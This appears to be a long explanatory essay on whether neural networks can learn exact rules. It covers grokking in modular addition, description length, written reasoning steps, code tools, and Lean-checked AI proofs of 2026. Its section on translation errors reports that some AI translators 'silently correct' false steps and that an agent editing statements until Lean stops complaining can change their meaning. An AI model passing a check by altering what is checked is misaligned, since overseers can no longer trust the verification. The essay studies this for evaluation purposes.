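In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that networks can learn exact rules, but not that scale brings them closer. Browning works on the philosophy of AI, and LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. They agree with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, and that this takes precision, since moving the parentheses can change an answer: (3 − 2) − 1 is 0, but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. But they doubt that designers have to build this ability in. They think a network can learn it from many examples of symbols in use, much as people invented words and maps to coordinate their work and each generation learned them anew.

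They also point out that critics have declared neural networks stuck several times since the 1960s, most recently over the need for hand-labelled data, and that each obstacle proved temporary. This is a fair warning against predicting failure, but those obstacles limited how good the results were, whereas an exact rule allows no errors. The optimism also depends on treating symbolic reasoning as a matter of degree. When a user asked the image generator DALL-E for a beagle in a pink harness, it sometimes drew a pink beagle. Many researchers see this as a hurdle to overcome, while Marcus sees evidence that the system doesn't grasp the sentence's logical structure.

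Browning and LeCun reject the second belief. They list the idea that scaling up is enough for human-like intelligence among the silliest bits of hype.

### The bitter lesson

People who believe in scale often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which he concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to teach computers what people know about the game. The same happened in Go some 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision show a similar pattern.

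Sutton's essay doesn't discuss exact rules. He wanted methods that can find "good approximations" to a world of endless complexity. In his chess example, programmers wrote in the rules for moving the pieces, so the program didn't have to learn that firm part.

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel remarked that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton was sceptical of such models, which he said also rely on a lot of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He added that "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well". He said that gradient descent will find the solution to the training problems if there is only one, but if there are several, nothing in the method favours the one that also works on new problems.

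Patel objected that language models had progressed from failing at basic arithmetic to winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that nobody knows enough about what these models were trained on to say why they succeed. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures, and larger models add longer numbers without error, so ability has clearly grown with scale. It's harder to tell from these results whether a network has learned a rule exactly. Small networks are better for testing this, because researchers can control all the training data and test every input.

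### A network that memorised first and generalised later

Modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. They used 30% of them, about 3,830, for training and the rest for testing. The transformer received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes just before 6.

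The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low for thousands more passes through the training set. Then, after about 10,000 passes, it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

The loss that Nanda and colleagues report for the trained network implies that it made no errors. Its average cross-entropy on the 8,939 unseen sums was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. If the network gets a sum wrong, some wrong answer is at least as probable as the right one, so the right answer has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss on that sum is at least 0.69. A single error would therefore raise the average to more than 0.00007, about 300 times the reported figure. Training lowered the average loss on less than a third of the table, and the resulting network got every sum in the table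 right.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds. The method is easier to see with the modulus 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are placed in order around a circle, about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as dividing the sum of the numbers by 7 and keeping the remainder.

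The network's first layer has learned to turn each number into the cosine and sine of such an angle. The next layers combine these values for the two numbers, whose angles are A and B, using the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar one for the sine. The last layer gives each possible answer c a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of c. The score is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

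Higher frequencies use larger steps around the circle. Each number is 102.9 degrees beyond the last at frequency 2, and 154.3 degrees beyond it at frequency 3. The network adds the scores from several frequencies and chooses the answer with the largest total. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are as follows.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
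| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The scores come from smooth waves, but the answer is exactly 2. The scores don't have to be accurate, because the right answer leads by 3.5 and still wins if every score is off by as much as 1.7. With frequency 1 alone, it would lead its neighbours 1 and 3 by only 0.38, and an error of 0.2 in each score could change the answer.

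With 113 numbers on the circle, a single wave scores the right answer only 0.0015 higher than the best wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one 2.59, a lead of 2.41. Wrong answers can score close to the right one at some of these frequencies, but none does so at all five.

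To check their account, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five waves. The loss on unseen sums fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of what it had been, which suggests that the rest of the scores was noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss a lot.

### Noisy parts and an exact whole

The individual units are less exact than their sum. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network with 512 hidden units to add modulo 23. Each unit learned a wave of one frequency with its own starting point on the circle. A unit's contribution to the scores includes unwanted terms that depend on this starting point. Units of the same frequency have starting points spread evenly around the circle, so most of the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds the contributions together. He,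 Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

For units that square their input, the algebra leaves a wave that peaks at a + b and two unwanted waves, half as high, that peak at a + a and b + b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with all three frequencies, the right answer, 2, scores 1.25. The answers 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4) score 0.375 each, and the rest score −0.5. He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator function", but choosing the largest score still gives the right answer for every pair.

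### Why the network stopped relying on memory

Once the network had memorised the training sums, its error on them was almost zero, so there was little left to correct. But Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With their settings, weight decay alone halves a weight in about 700 updates. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than the circle method, so weight decay favours the circle method once both fit the training data.

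Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them increasingly to answer the training sums, while its loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers. The network's accuracy on unseen sums jumped only then, at the end of a gradual process.

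This qualifies what Sutton told Patel. Reducing the training error alone may not favour a solution that generalises, but developers rarely rely on that alone, and adding a penalty on the weights can favour such a solution. In the grokking experiments by Nanda and colleagues, less weight decay meant a longer delay before networks generalised, and networks without weight decay or some other restraint on memorising never did. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

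*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which grokking can occur even without weight decay. Whether and when it does depends on the initial weights, the strength of the pattern, the amount of regularisation, and the number of examples relative to the size of the problem, so training for longer does not reliably produce an exact rule. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a theory of why the delay before generalisation is so long, which it says earlier studies had not explained.

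### From a table to an algorithm

Modular addition supports the view that training can produce an exact rule without built-in symbols, but the network has learned only a finite table. It has codes for the numbers 0 to 112 and none for 113, so handling larger numbers would require adding codes and retraining. A larger modulus would not give ordinary addition, because large sums would still wrap round to small numbers. It would also need more precision or more frequencies, because with a single frequency the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer shrinks roughly with the square of the modulus, to 0.00002 at a modulus of 1,000.

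Ordinary addition with carrying uses the same small table at every place, with one entry for each of the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. Grokking makes it plausible that a network could learn such a table exactly. To learn the algorithm, the network would also have to learn to apply the table at every place, which modular addition does not require.

Networks do not always learn the same method, even for the finite task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that different training settings led to different circuits. Simple fully connected networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The difference would matter only if the task had inputs on which the circuits disagreed, and there are none when both give the right answer for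 every entry in the table.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Some researchers suspect that modular addition is one example of a general pattern, and that deep learning is already a workable form of program synthesis, the method Chollet recommends as a remedy for deep learning's weaknesses. On this hypothesis, gradient descent finds programs that are never written out as code.

The theoretical ideal behind the hypothesis is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It weights every program that could have produced the data by its length, halving the weight for each extra bit. No computer can do this in full, partly because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish.

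Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe a related principle called minimum description length. It selects the hypothesis h that minimises

(bits needed to describe h) + (bits needed to describe the data with the help of h).

For modular addition, one hypothesis is a list of the training answers. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a list of 3,830 takes about 26,000 bits. Another hypothesis is the expression (a+b)%113, where % means "keep the remainder". It gives all the answers in nine characters, or 72 bits at 8 bits per character. The expression is shorter than the list once there are 11 examples, and its length stays the same as more are added. A learner that prefers short descriptions will therefore choose a true rule over a list of cases if the rule is short and there are enough examples.

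Supporters of the hypothesis admit that nobody has proved it, or even stated it precisely. A program is made of distinct parts, and changing one part can change everything the program does, whereas a network's weights vary continuously. If someone gradually changed one network's weights into another's, there would be no obvious point at which the first program became the second, so it isn't clear what "the program" of a network is.

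It is also unclear how gradient descent, which follows a local slope, could find programs too long for a direct search. Direct evidence is limited, because researchers have read complete algorithms out of only a few networks, most of them small. In large language models, they can usually explain only a small part of what happens.

### What a preference for simplicity selects

Even an ideal search for short programs may choose the wrong rule. Someone who learned the calendar from the years 1901 to 2099 would find that every fourth year is a leap year. This rule fits all the data and is shorter than the true one. But it fails in 2100, and more examples from the same years would not correct it.

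It's also uncertain how strongly networks are biased toward short programs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews studies of the yes-or-no functions that networks with random weights compute before training. Simple functions appear far more often than complicated ones, but this bias disappears in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Part of the argument also relies on functions that nearly always give the same answer, since these have short descriptions. The function that checks whether an even number of bits are 1 has a short description too, but it is true for half of all inputs, so a bias toward functions that nearly always give the same answer would not help a network learn it.

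Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether training would preserve an exact rule. They started with small networks that predicted the next symbol perfectly in six artificial languages, such as strings of matched parentheses, and optimised them further. In one version of the experiment, optimisation could change a network's structure as well as its weights. For matched parentheses, penalising the squares of the weights left test loss 10.7% above the best possible, while penalising the number of bits needed to describe the network kept test loss within 0.1% of the best possible.

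A penalty on large weights works differently because a small weight can still hold a lot of information. Abudy and colleagues give the example of 0.02234, which is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 rather than 1/10). So weight decay, which helped the modular network find a rule, is at best a rough substitute for a preference for short programs. But the bit count changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Abudy and colleagues had to use a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results. When they trained three of the perfect networks by gradient descent, with the usual penalties or none, the networks drifted away from the exact solution, as Van den Broeck's had.

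Counting bits did not always preserve the rule either. For a small fragment of English, the search started from a perfect network of 870 bits and shortened it to 414. The shorter network fitted the training data slightly better, but it gave zero probability to at least one continuation that the grammar allows. Preferring simplicity led to a wrong rule, much as in the calendar example.

Shaw and colleagues devised a differentiable measure of description length for transformers, and set a network's weights by hand to solve an algorithmic task. This solution scored well on the measure and generalised well, but standard training from random weights failed to find it.

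### Signs of grokking in larger models

If grokking also occurs in language models, more training might turn memorised cases into rules there too. This is hard to check because these models see most of their training text only about once and have no separate set of unseen cases for each skill. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten stages in the training of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it became and stayed low. Results on related test questions improved only later, and the delay was longer for harder material. The model went from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data.

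Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise Li and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues gave each stage of the model some extra training before testing it, so the original training may not be the only cause of their results. They also defined grokking by the training loss, with no unseen examples of the same task for comparison.

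Muckatira and colleagues instead trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested them on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They compared pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with pairs whose key phrase had not. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. A sixth pattern showed no delay. The delay also varied with model size, so the study doesn't establish that larger models generalise sooner. A model that reaches 80% accuracy also still gets up to one pair in five wrong, whereas the modular network made no errors in its table.

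## The view that exactness can come from written steps, tools and proof checkers

Unlike the views so far, a third view allows the network itself to be approximate, as long as something exact carries out or checks its output. The network might write out its reasoning in small steps, write a program for a computer to run, or submit a proof to a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

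The idea is older than language models. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990), a founder of AI research, said it was wrong to ask whether neural networks or symbolic programs were the better approach. He thought networks were inherently poor at reasoning, while symbolic programs reasoned well but could not represent the uncertain, approximate connections that suggest what to try next. He wanted larger systems in which each would make up for the other's weaknesses. Researchers now call such combinations neuro-symbolic.

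In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with fellow computer scientist Bill Gasarch, Lance Fortnow recalls making a similar suggestion in 2022. Machine learning seemed unable to multiply large numbers, and he imagined combining it with symbolic mathematical tools. He dreamed of a system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. He admits he did not imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves in less than five years.

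### Writing out the steps

György and colleagues tested written steps on the kind of logic puzzle that BERT had failed to learn exactly. They trained a transformer only on rule-first puzzles and tested it on both rule-first and label-first ones. One version had to answer immediately, and the other wrote out the steps of forward chaining first.

In one puzzle, the only fact is "frail". The rules are "if wrong and frail then impartial" and "if frail then grumpy", and the question is whether "grumpy" follows. The first rule doesn't apply because "wrong" is not a known fact. The model writes down the known fact, copies the second rule, and writes "grumpy" as a new fact. It then rewrites the list with both facts and answers yes.

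With written steps, the model's accuracy was 1.0 on rule-first puzzles and 0.999 on label-first puzzles, which it had never trained on. The version without written steps did much worse on both. BERT had to use another layer for each round of forward chaining. A model that writes down its intermediate results can use the same weights for every round, so it only has to learn how to do one round.

György and colleagues still deny that this is exact learning. The model gets about one label-first puzzle in a thousand wrong, and these are well-formed puzzles that the rule-first method could also have produced, so the worst-case loss is 1, as it was for the imaginary adder. Even a perfect score on random puzzles would not rule out rare errors. György and colleagues say that teaching the algorithm changes which shortcuts the model learns, "if any", which leaves open whether some remain.

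Written steps alone don't guarantee a correct answer, since the same network produces each of them and errors can add up over a long procedure. But someone else can check them. For these puzzles, a short program could confirm that each copied rule appears in the puzzle and that its conditions are on the list of facts. For an answer of "no", it would also have to confirm that no remaining rule can add a new fact. If the program rejected any answer that failed these checks, no wrong answer would get through, even if the network still made mistakes.

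### Handing the calculation to a program

A language model that can run code doesn't have to do addition itself. To add 1 to a row of twenty 9s, it can write a one-line Python program, and the computer will carry the 1 through all twenty places. The same approach works for Chollet's example of sorting.

Running a program guarantees only that the computer carries out the instructions it receives. If the model copies nineteen 9s instead of twenty, the result is the exact answer to a different sum. The model may also choose the wrong program. If a shop needs to check whether a customer's balance covers the price, and the model writes > instead of ≥, the program will refuse every customer who has exactly the right amount. Number formats can also cause errors. Python stores whole numbers exactly at any length, but if the model writes 10¹⁷ as a decimal number, adding 1 leaves it unchanged, because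 that format keeps only about 16 digits.

Even so, the network's task is much easier, because it only has to pick a suitable program and copy the input correctly, instead of getting every carry in every sum right. The program is also short enough for a person to read, unlike a network's weights, and a proof that a sorting program is correct covers every list it receives.

Exact rules can also be part of training. Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* describes methods that add a penalty to the loss whenever a network's outputs violate a logical constraint. Suppose a network gives "x is larger than y" a degree of 0.9, "y is larger than z" 0.8, and "x is larger than z" only 0.3. In fuzzy logic, the first two statements hold together to degree 0.8, so the conclusion falls short by 0.5. That shortfall can serve as the penalty, which gradient descent can then reduce.

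According to Belle, almost all studies of such penalties find that they work much better than expecting the network to learn the constraint from data. However, a penalty only discourages violations on the training inputs. To rule out violations for all inputs, the constraint has to be built into the network's design, as in the network that ranks objects by a single estimated size. Belle notes that some designs satisfy their constraints completely.

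### How a proof checker makes guesses reliable

Running a program works when someone knows a procedure that gives the answer. There is no practical procedure for finding proofs of hard theorems, but checking a finished proof is routine once every step is written in a formal language. A neural network can therefore guess a proof, and an exact program can check it.

Lean is the proof checker used for many of the AI proofs of 2026. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). Lean treats a proved theorem rather like a function. One theorem in its library takes a proof that a > b and a proof that b > c, and returns a proof that a > c. If someone supplies the two proofs in the wrong order, the middle terms no longer match and Lean rejects the step. "Is a valid proof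 of this statement" is thus a firm concept, which Lean can check without any judgment of how convincing the argument is.

A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check. The rest of Lean, and any AI model connected to it, can contain errors without making a false theorem pass, because they only produce candidate proofs for the kernel to check. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging submitted proofs, can run a second kernel called nanoda alongside the built-in one.

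Suppose a network's attempts at a proof are right 1% of the time. If the kernel rejects every wrong attempt, the network will need 100 attempts on average, but every proof that passes will be right. A less accurate network would need more attempts, but the accepted proofs would be just as reliable.

This depends on the checker being exact. György and colleagues mention training a second network to reject incorrect solutions, which may be easier than training one to solve the problems. Suppose this verifier accepts every correct proof and only 1% of the wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, it accepts those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so almost half of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

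György and colleagues agree that when a problem is given in symbolic form, a system of this kind can guarantee correct answers, and that poor learning will only slow it down. Their examples are AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, and AlphaZero, its program for chess and other board games. The guarantee is much stronger for AlphaProof, because the rules of chess ensure only that AlphaZero's moves are legal, not that they are good.

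A proof checker can't guarantee an answer. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October 2026, its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. If exact learning requires the right answer to every well-formed question, a prover that often finds nothing doesn't meet that standard. But it does avoid the imaginary adder's fault of giving wrong answers that look just like right ones.

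### Two proofs that Lean has checked

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many more products. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the example of a 13 × 13 table, which has more than six billion products.

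The minus signs allow shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only like a fixed power of n, the number of rows. Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *VP ≠ VNP*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c greater than 0. Any fixed power of n, such as nᵏ, equals 2^(k·log n) if the logarithm is to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k·log n for every k, no fixed power is enough.

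Testing could not have established this, because the theorem rules out every way of combining additions and multiplications. Both companies supplied Lean versions of their proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this certifies them well beyond what a mathematics journal normally requires. The Czech site Root.cz, in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), reports that Anthropic's proof also passed three independently written checkers.

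The other proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, shows more of how the work was divided. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. People have often made mistakes when trying to prove it. Anthropic recounts that entrants produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year after a German prize was announced in 1908. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it.

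In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had written a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Wiles's paper has 129 pages, but it relies on centuries of published mathematics. Much of that mathematics was missing from Lean's library, so Claude had to prove it too.

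The first attempts failed. Dozens of Claude agents working in parallel soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved the work to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a map of the theorems and their dependencies. The agents used the map to decide what to prove next, and they could work separately because any agent can safely use a theorem that Lean has accepted. The agents therefore relied partly on structure outside the network, in the map and the checked theorems.

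For some proofs, a proof checker is the only practical means of verification. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative, who declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later, too soon for anyone to have read it.

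### Errors in translation

Lean checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one a person had in mind. Somebody has to translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, and if a network does this, the system again depends on a learned component. György and colleagues make this objection to autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal language. In the 2025 study they cite, a network correctly translated 76% of statements that resembled its training data and 46% of those that did not.

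Newer models do far better. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean. They first checked whether each translation compiled, meaning that it was valid Lean. Two language models then judged whether it had the same meaning as the original. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and see its error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted its translations for only 57.7% of all the statements. People then reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. They confirmed that 54 of these, almost a quarter of all the agent's translations, had the wrong meaning.

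Lean's feedback was partly responsible. It accounted for most of the agent's gains in compiling, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing a statement until Lean stops reporting errors can easily change what the statement means.

Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted for 83% of the statements. GPT-5.2 by itself had managed 21%. Most of the remaining rejections seem to be mistakes by the judge, since a review found errors in only 4 of the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it reviewed some of its own translations. But Lean also proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent even though the judge had graded them differently. If the review is right, the known errors amount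 to about 1% of the two models' 454 translations. There may be a few more among the accepted translations, because people rejected about 4% of the accepted translations they checked from earlier systems.

Textbook statements are mostly true, so tests that use them can miss cases where a translator turns a false statement into a true one. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make them false. They then used an automated prover to search for a proof of each translation. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the prover found a proof for one, the translator must have changed the meaning.

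One of their steps assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and contains the number 45. They changed the 45 to 51, which made the step false. A translator called Kimina had correctly declared x a real number when translating the original step, but it declared x a natural number when translating the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an assumption that can never hold, so the translation of the false step was a provable theorem.

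Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four specialised translators they tested did it often, and those that were best at translating correct steps did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. Silent correction would be especially harmful if people used Lean to check a language model's written steps, because the translator could repair the mistakes the check was meant to find.

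The method can also miss errors. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would pass, even though it preserved only whether each step was true. *FaithformBench* therefore gives a lower limit on how often translators change the meaning.

### Checking the statement instead of the proof

The best reply to the translation objection is that a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and a mathematician can read the Lean version of that statement in a minute. Anthropic didn't have to rely on its own translation, because Lean's community library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the theorem. A comparison program confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude can't have added a convenient assumption.

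The translations inside the proof matter much less. If an agent misstates one of the 29,500 intermediate theorems, the misstated version may be useless, but it is still a theorem, and Lean will accept only what follows from it. The mistake wastes time but can't make the final result false. People only need to check the final statement and the definitions it uses.

The definitions can take more work. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. Stating VP ≠ VNP also requires defining families of polynomials and the circuits that compute them, and an error in those definitions would result in a correct proof of some other theorem. According to NDTV, Anthropic's documentation for the proof explains that Lean doesn't establish whether the formal statements capture everything in the paper. A specialist who wants to be sure still has to read the definitions,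 though not the rest of the code.

This reply works well for famous theorems, which people state once and use for centuries. It works less well for questions people ask an assistant about tax or insurance, because each one needs its own translation and few users could tell whether the Lean version was right. György and colleagues point out that examples for training a translator are also harder to find outside mathematics.

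Some statements cannot be translated faithfully into formal language. For example, a formal rule about vehicles must either include or exclude elevators, even though they are a borderline case. A proof checker can then verify what follows from that choice, but not whether the choice was right. Minsky thought everyday reality was too disorderly for universally valid axioms, and wanted the flexible half of his combined system to handle it. Even with a perfect checker, the network would still have to handle these cases, and being approximate is less of a fault there because the concept itself has no sharp boundary.

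### What the proofs show about the network

The proofs of 2026 are good evidence that a network and a checker together can reason without error over very long arguments, and they show that a learned system can, in practice, produce exact results in mathematics. But a checked proof omits the attempts that Lean rejected, so it reveals little about how accurate the network was or whether it had learned the rules of logic exactly.

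A rough calculation shows how inaccurate a network could be and still complete a proof with a checker's help. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the network gets each one right 99% of the time. Without any checking, only about one complete proof in 23,000 would be right. If Lean checks every step and the network retries the ones that fail, it would finish the proof in about 1,010 attempts at single steps. That is almost as quick as a perfect network, even though this one is far from having an exact rule.

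The network can't be guessing blindly, though. The number of possible proofs grows so quickly with their length that a checker attached to a random generator would never reach a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Lean checks proofs but doesn't suggest ideas for them. According to Fortnow and Gasarch, Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases, handling one with an argument about rank and the other with diagonalization, a very old technique in the theory of computation. Choosing such a strategy takes a sense of which methods might suit a problem, which is close to what Minsky hoped networks would contribute.

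Some of the network's individual steps may well follow an exact rule, as the small transformer's did for addition modulo 113. Finished proofs can't show whether they do, especially as the checker is often used from the start. Anthropic says that many of its recent results were formalised while Claude was still working on the proofs, and that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas. The results therefore don't show how often Claude would have gone wrong without Lean.

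## Whether a continuous system can carry out many discrete steps without drifting

Without a proof checker, a network has to rely on its own accuracy to complete a long procedure. It calculates with real numbers that are rarely exactly right, so small errors might build up over many steps until the result is useless. But continuity alone doesn't rule out exactness, because the voltages in a digital computer also vary continuously, and computers routinely carry out billions of steps without a mistake.

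### Two bands and a gap

Suppose a voltage passes through 1,000 amplifiers, each of which should copy it but adds 0.01 volts. The output is 10 volts too high. No amplifier can correct the error, because any voltage could be the intended one.

Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 with two separate bands of voltage. In TTL, for many years a standard family of chips, a gate outputs at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate reads anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. If a 1 leaves a gate at 2.4 volts and loses 0.3 volts on the way, the next gate still reads it as a 1. If that gate's output is also a 1, it sends out at least 2.4 volts again. Engineers call this restoration. Each gate rounds the signal to the nearest allowed value, so small errors don't add up, even over a thousand gates.

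The parts that do the rounding are continuous, and a smooth network unit can also round its signal if its weights are suitable. Suppose a sigmoid unit has a weight of 10 and a bias of −5, and its output is fed back in as its next input. Starting from 0.7, it produces 0.88, 0.98 and 0.99, and then stays there. Starting from 0.3, it produces 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01. With a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, however, every starting value moves towards 0.5, so 0.7 becomes 0.60 and then 0.55. The unit keeps two separate levels only if its weight is greater than 4.

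### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A large enough disturbance can still turn a 1 into a 0. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied machines in which every part gives the wrong output with some probability ε. These lectures appeared in print in 1956. One of his examples is a memory that keeps a bit by sending it round a loop. If the bit starts out right, the probability that it is still right after s cycles is

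½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per cycle, the probability that the memory is correct falls to 57% after 1,000 cycles. After 5,000 cycles it is practically 50%, the same as guessing.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority of their outputs. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The part that takes the majority can fail too, so the final output is wrong with probability

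ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is below 1/6, repeated majority votes hold the error at a fixed level a little above ε. With ε at 8%, for example, it settles at about 11%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error climbs towards 50%, however accurate the signal was at first. Extending the method to any network requires parts with an error rate below 0.73%, and the number of parts roughly triples with every layer. A calculation 100 layers deep would need about 5 × 10⁴⁷ parts, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

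He therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as a 1 if nearly all its wires carry a 1, as a 0 if nearly none do, and as undecided otherwise, which again gives two bands and a gap. The parts that calculate can double the share of wrong wires, so he placed restoring parts between them. These pass the wires through majority gates in groups of three. If 10% of the wires are wrong, one stage reduces the share to about 2.8% and a second to 0.2%. With reliable enough parts and enough wires, the probability that a whole bundle is wrong can be as small as the designer likes. Gács (1986) later stated more generally that stored information decays during a computation, so something has to maintain it actively.

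These results assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann shuffled the wires in each bundle to keep their errors independent, but he admitted that letting failures depend on one another would be more realistic.

### Where a language model rounds

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a few characters) at a time. To choose each token, it makes a pass through its layers, calculating with real numbers, and ends with a score for every token on a fixed list. If it always takes the token with the highest score, a 7 that scores barely above the alternatives enters the text as exactly the same 7 as one that scores far above them, so the next pass starts from a clean digit. Writing out steps thus lets the model round its results regularly. Within a pass, nothing forces the values into bands, although a trained network can still restore them to bands if its margins are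 wide enough.

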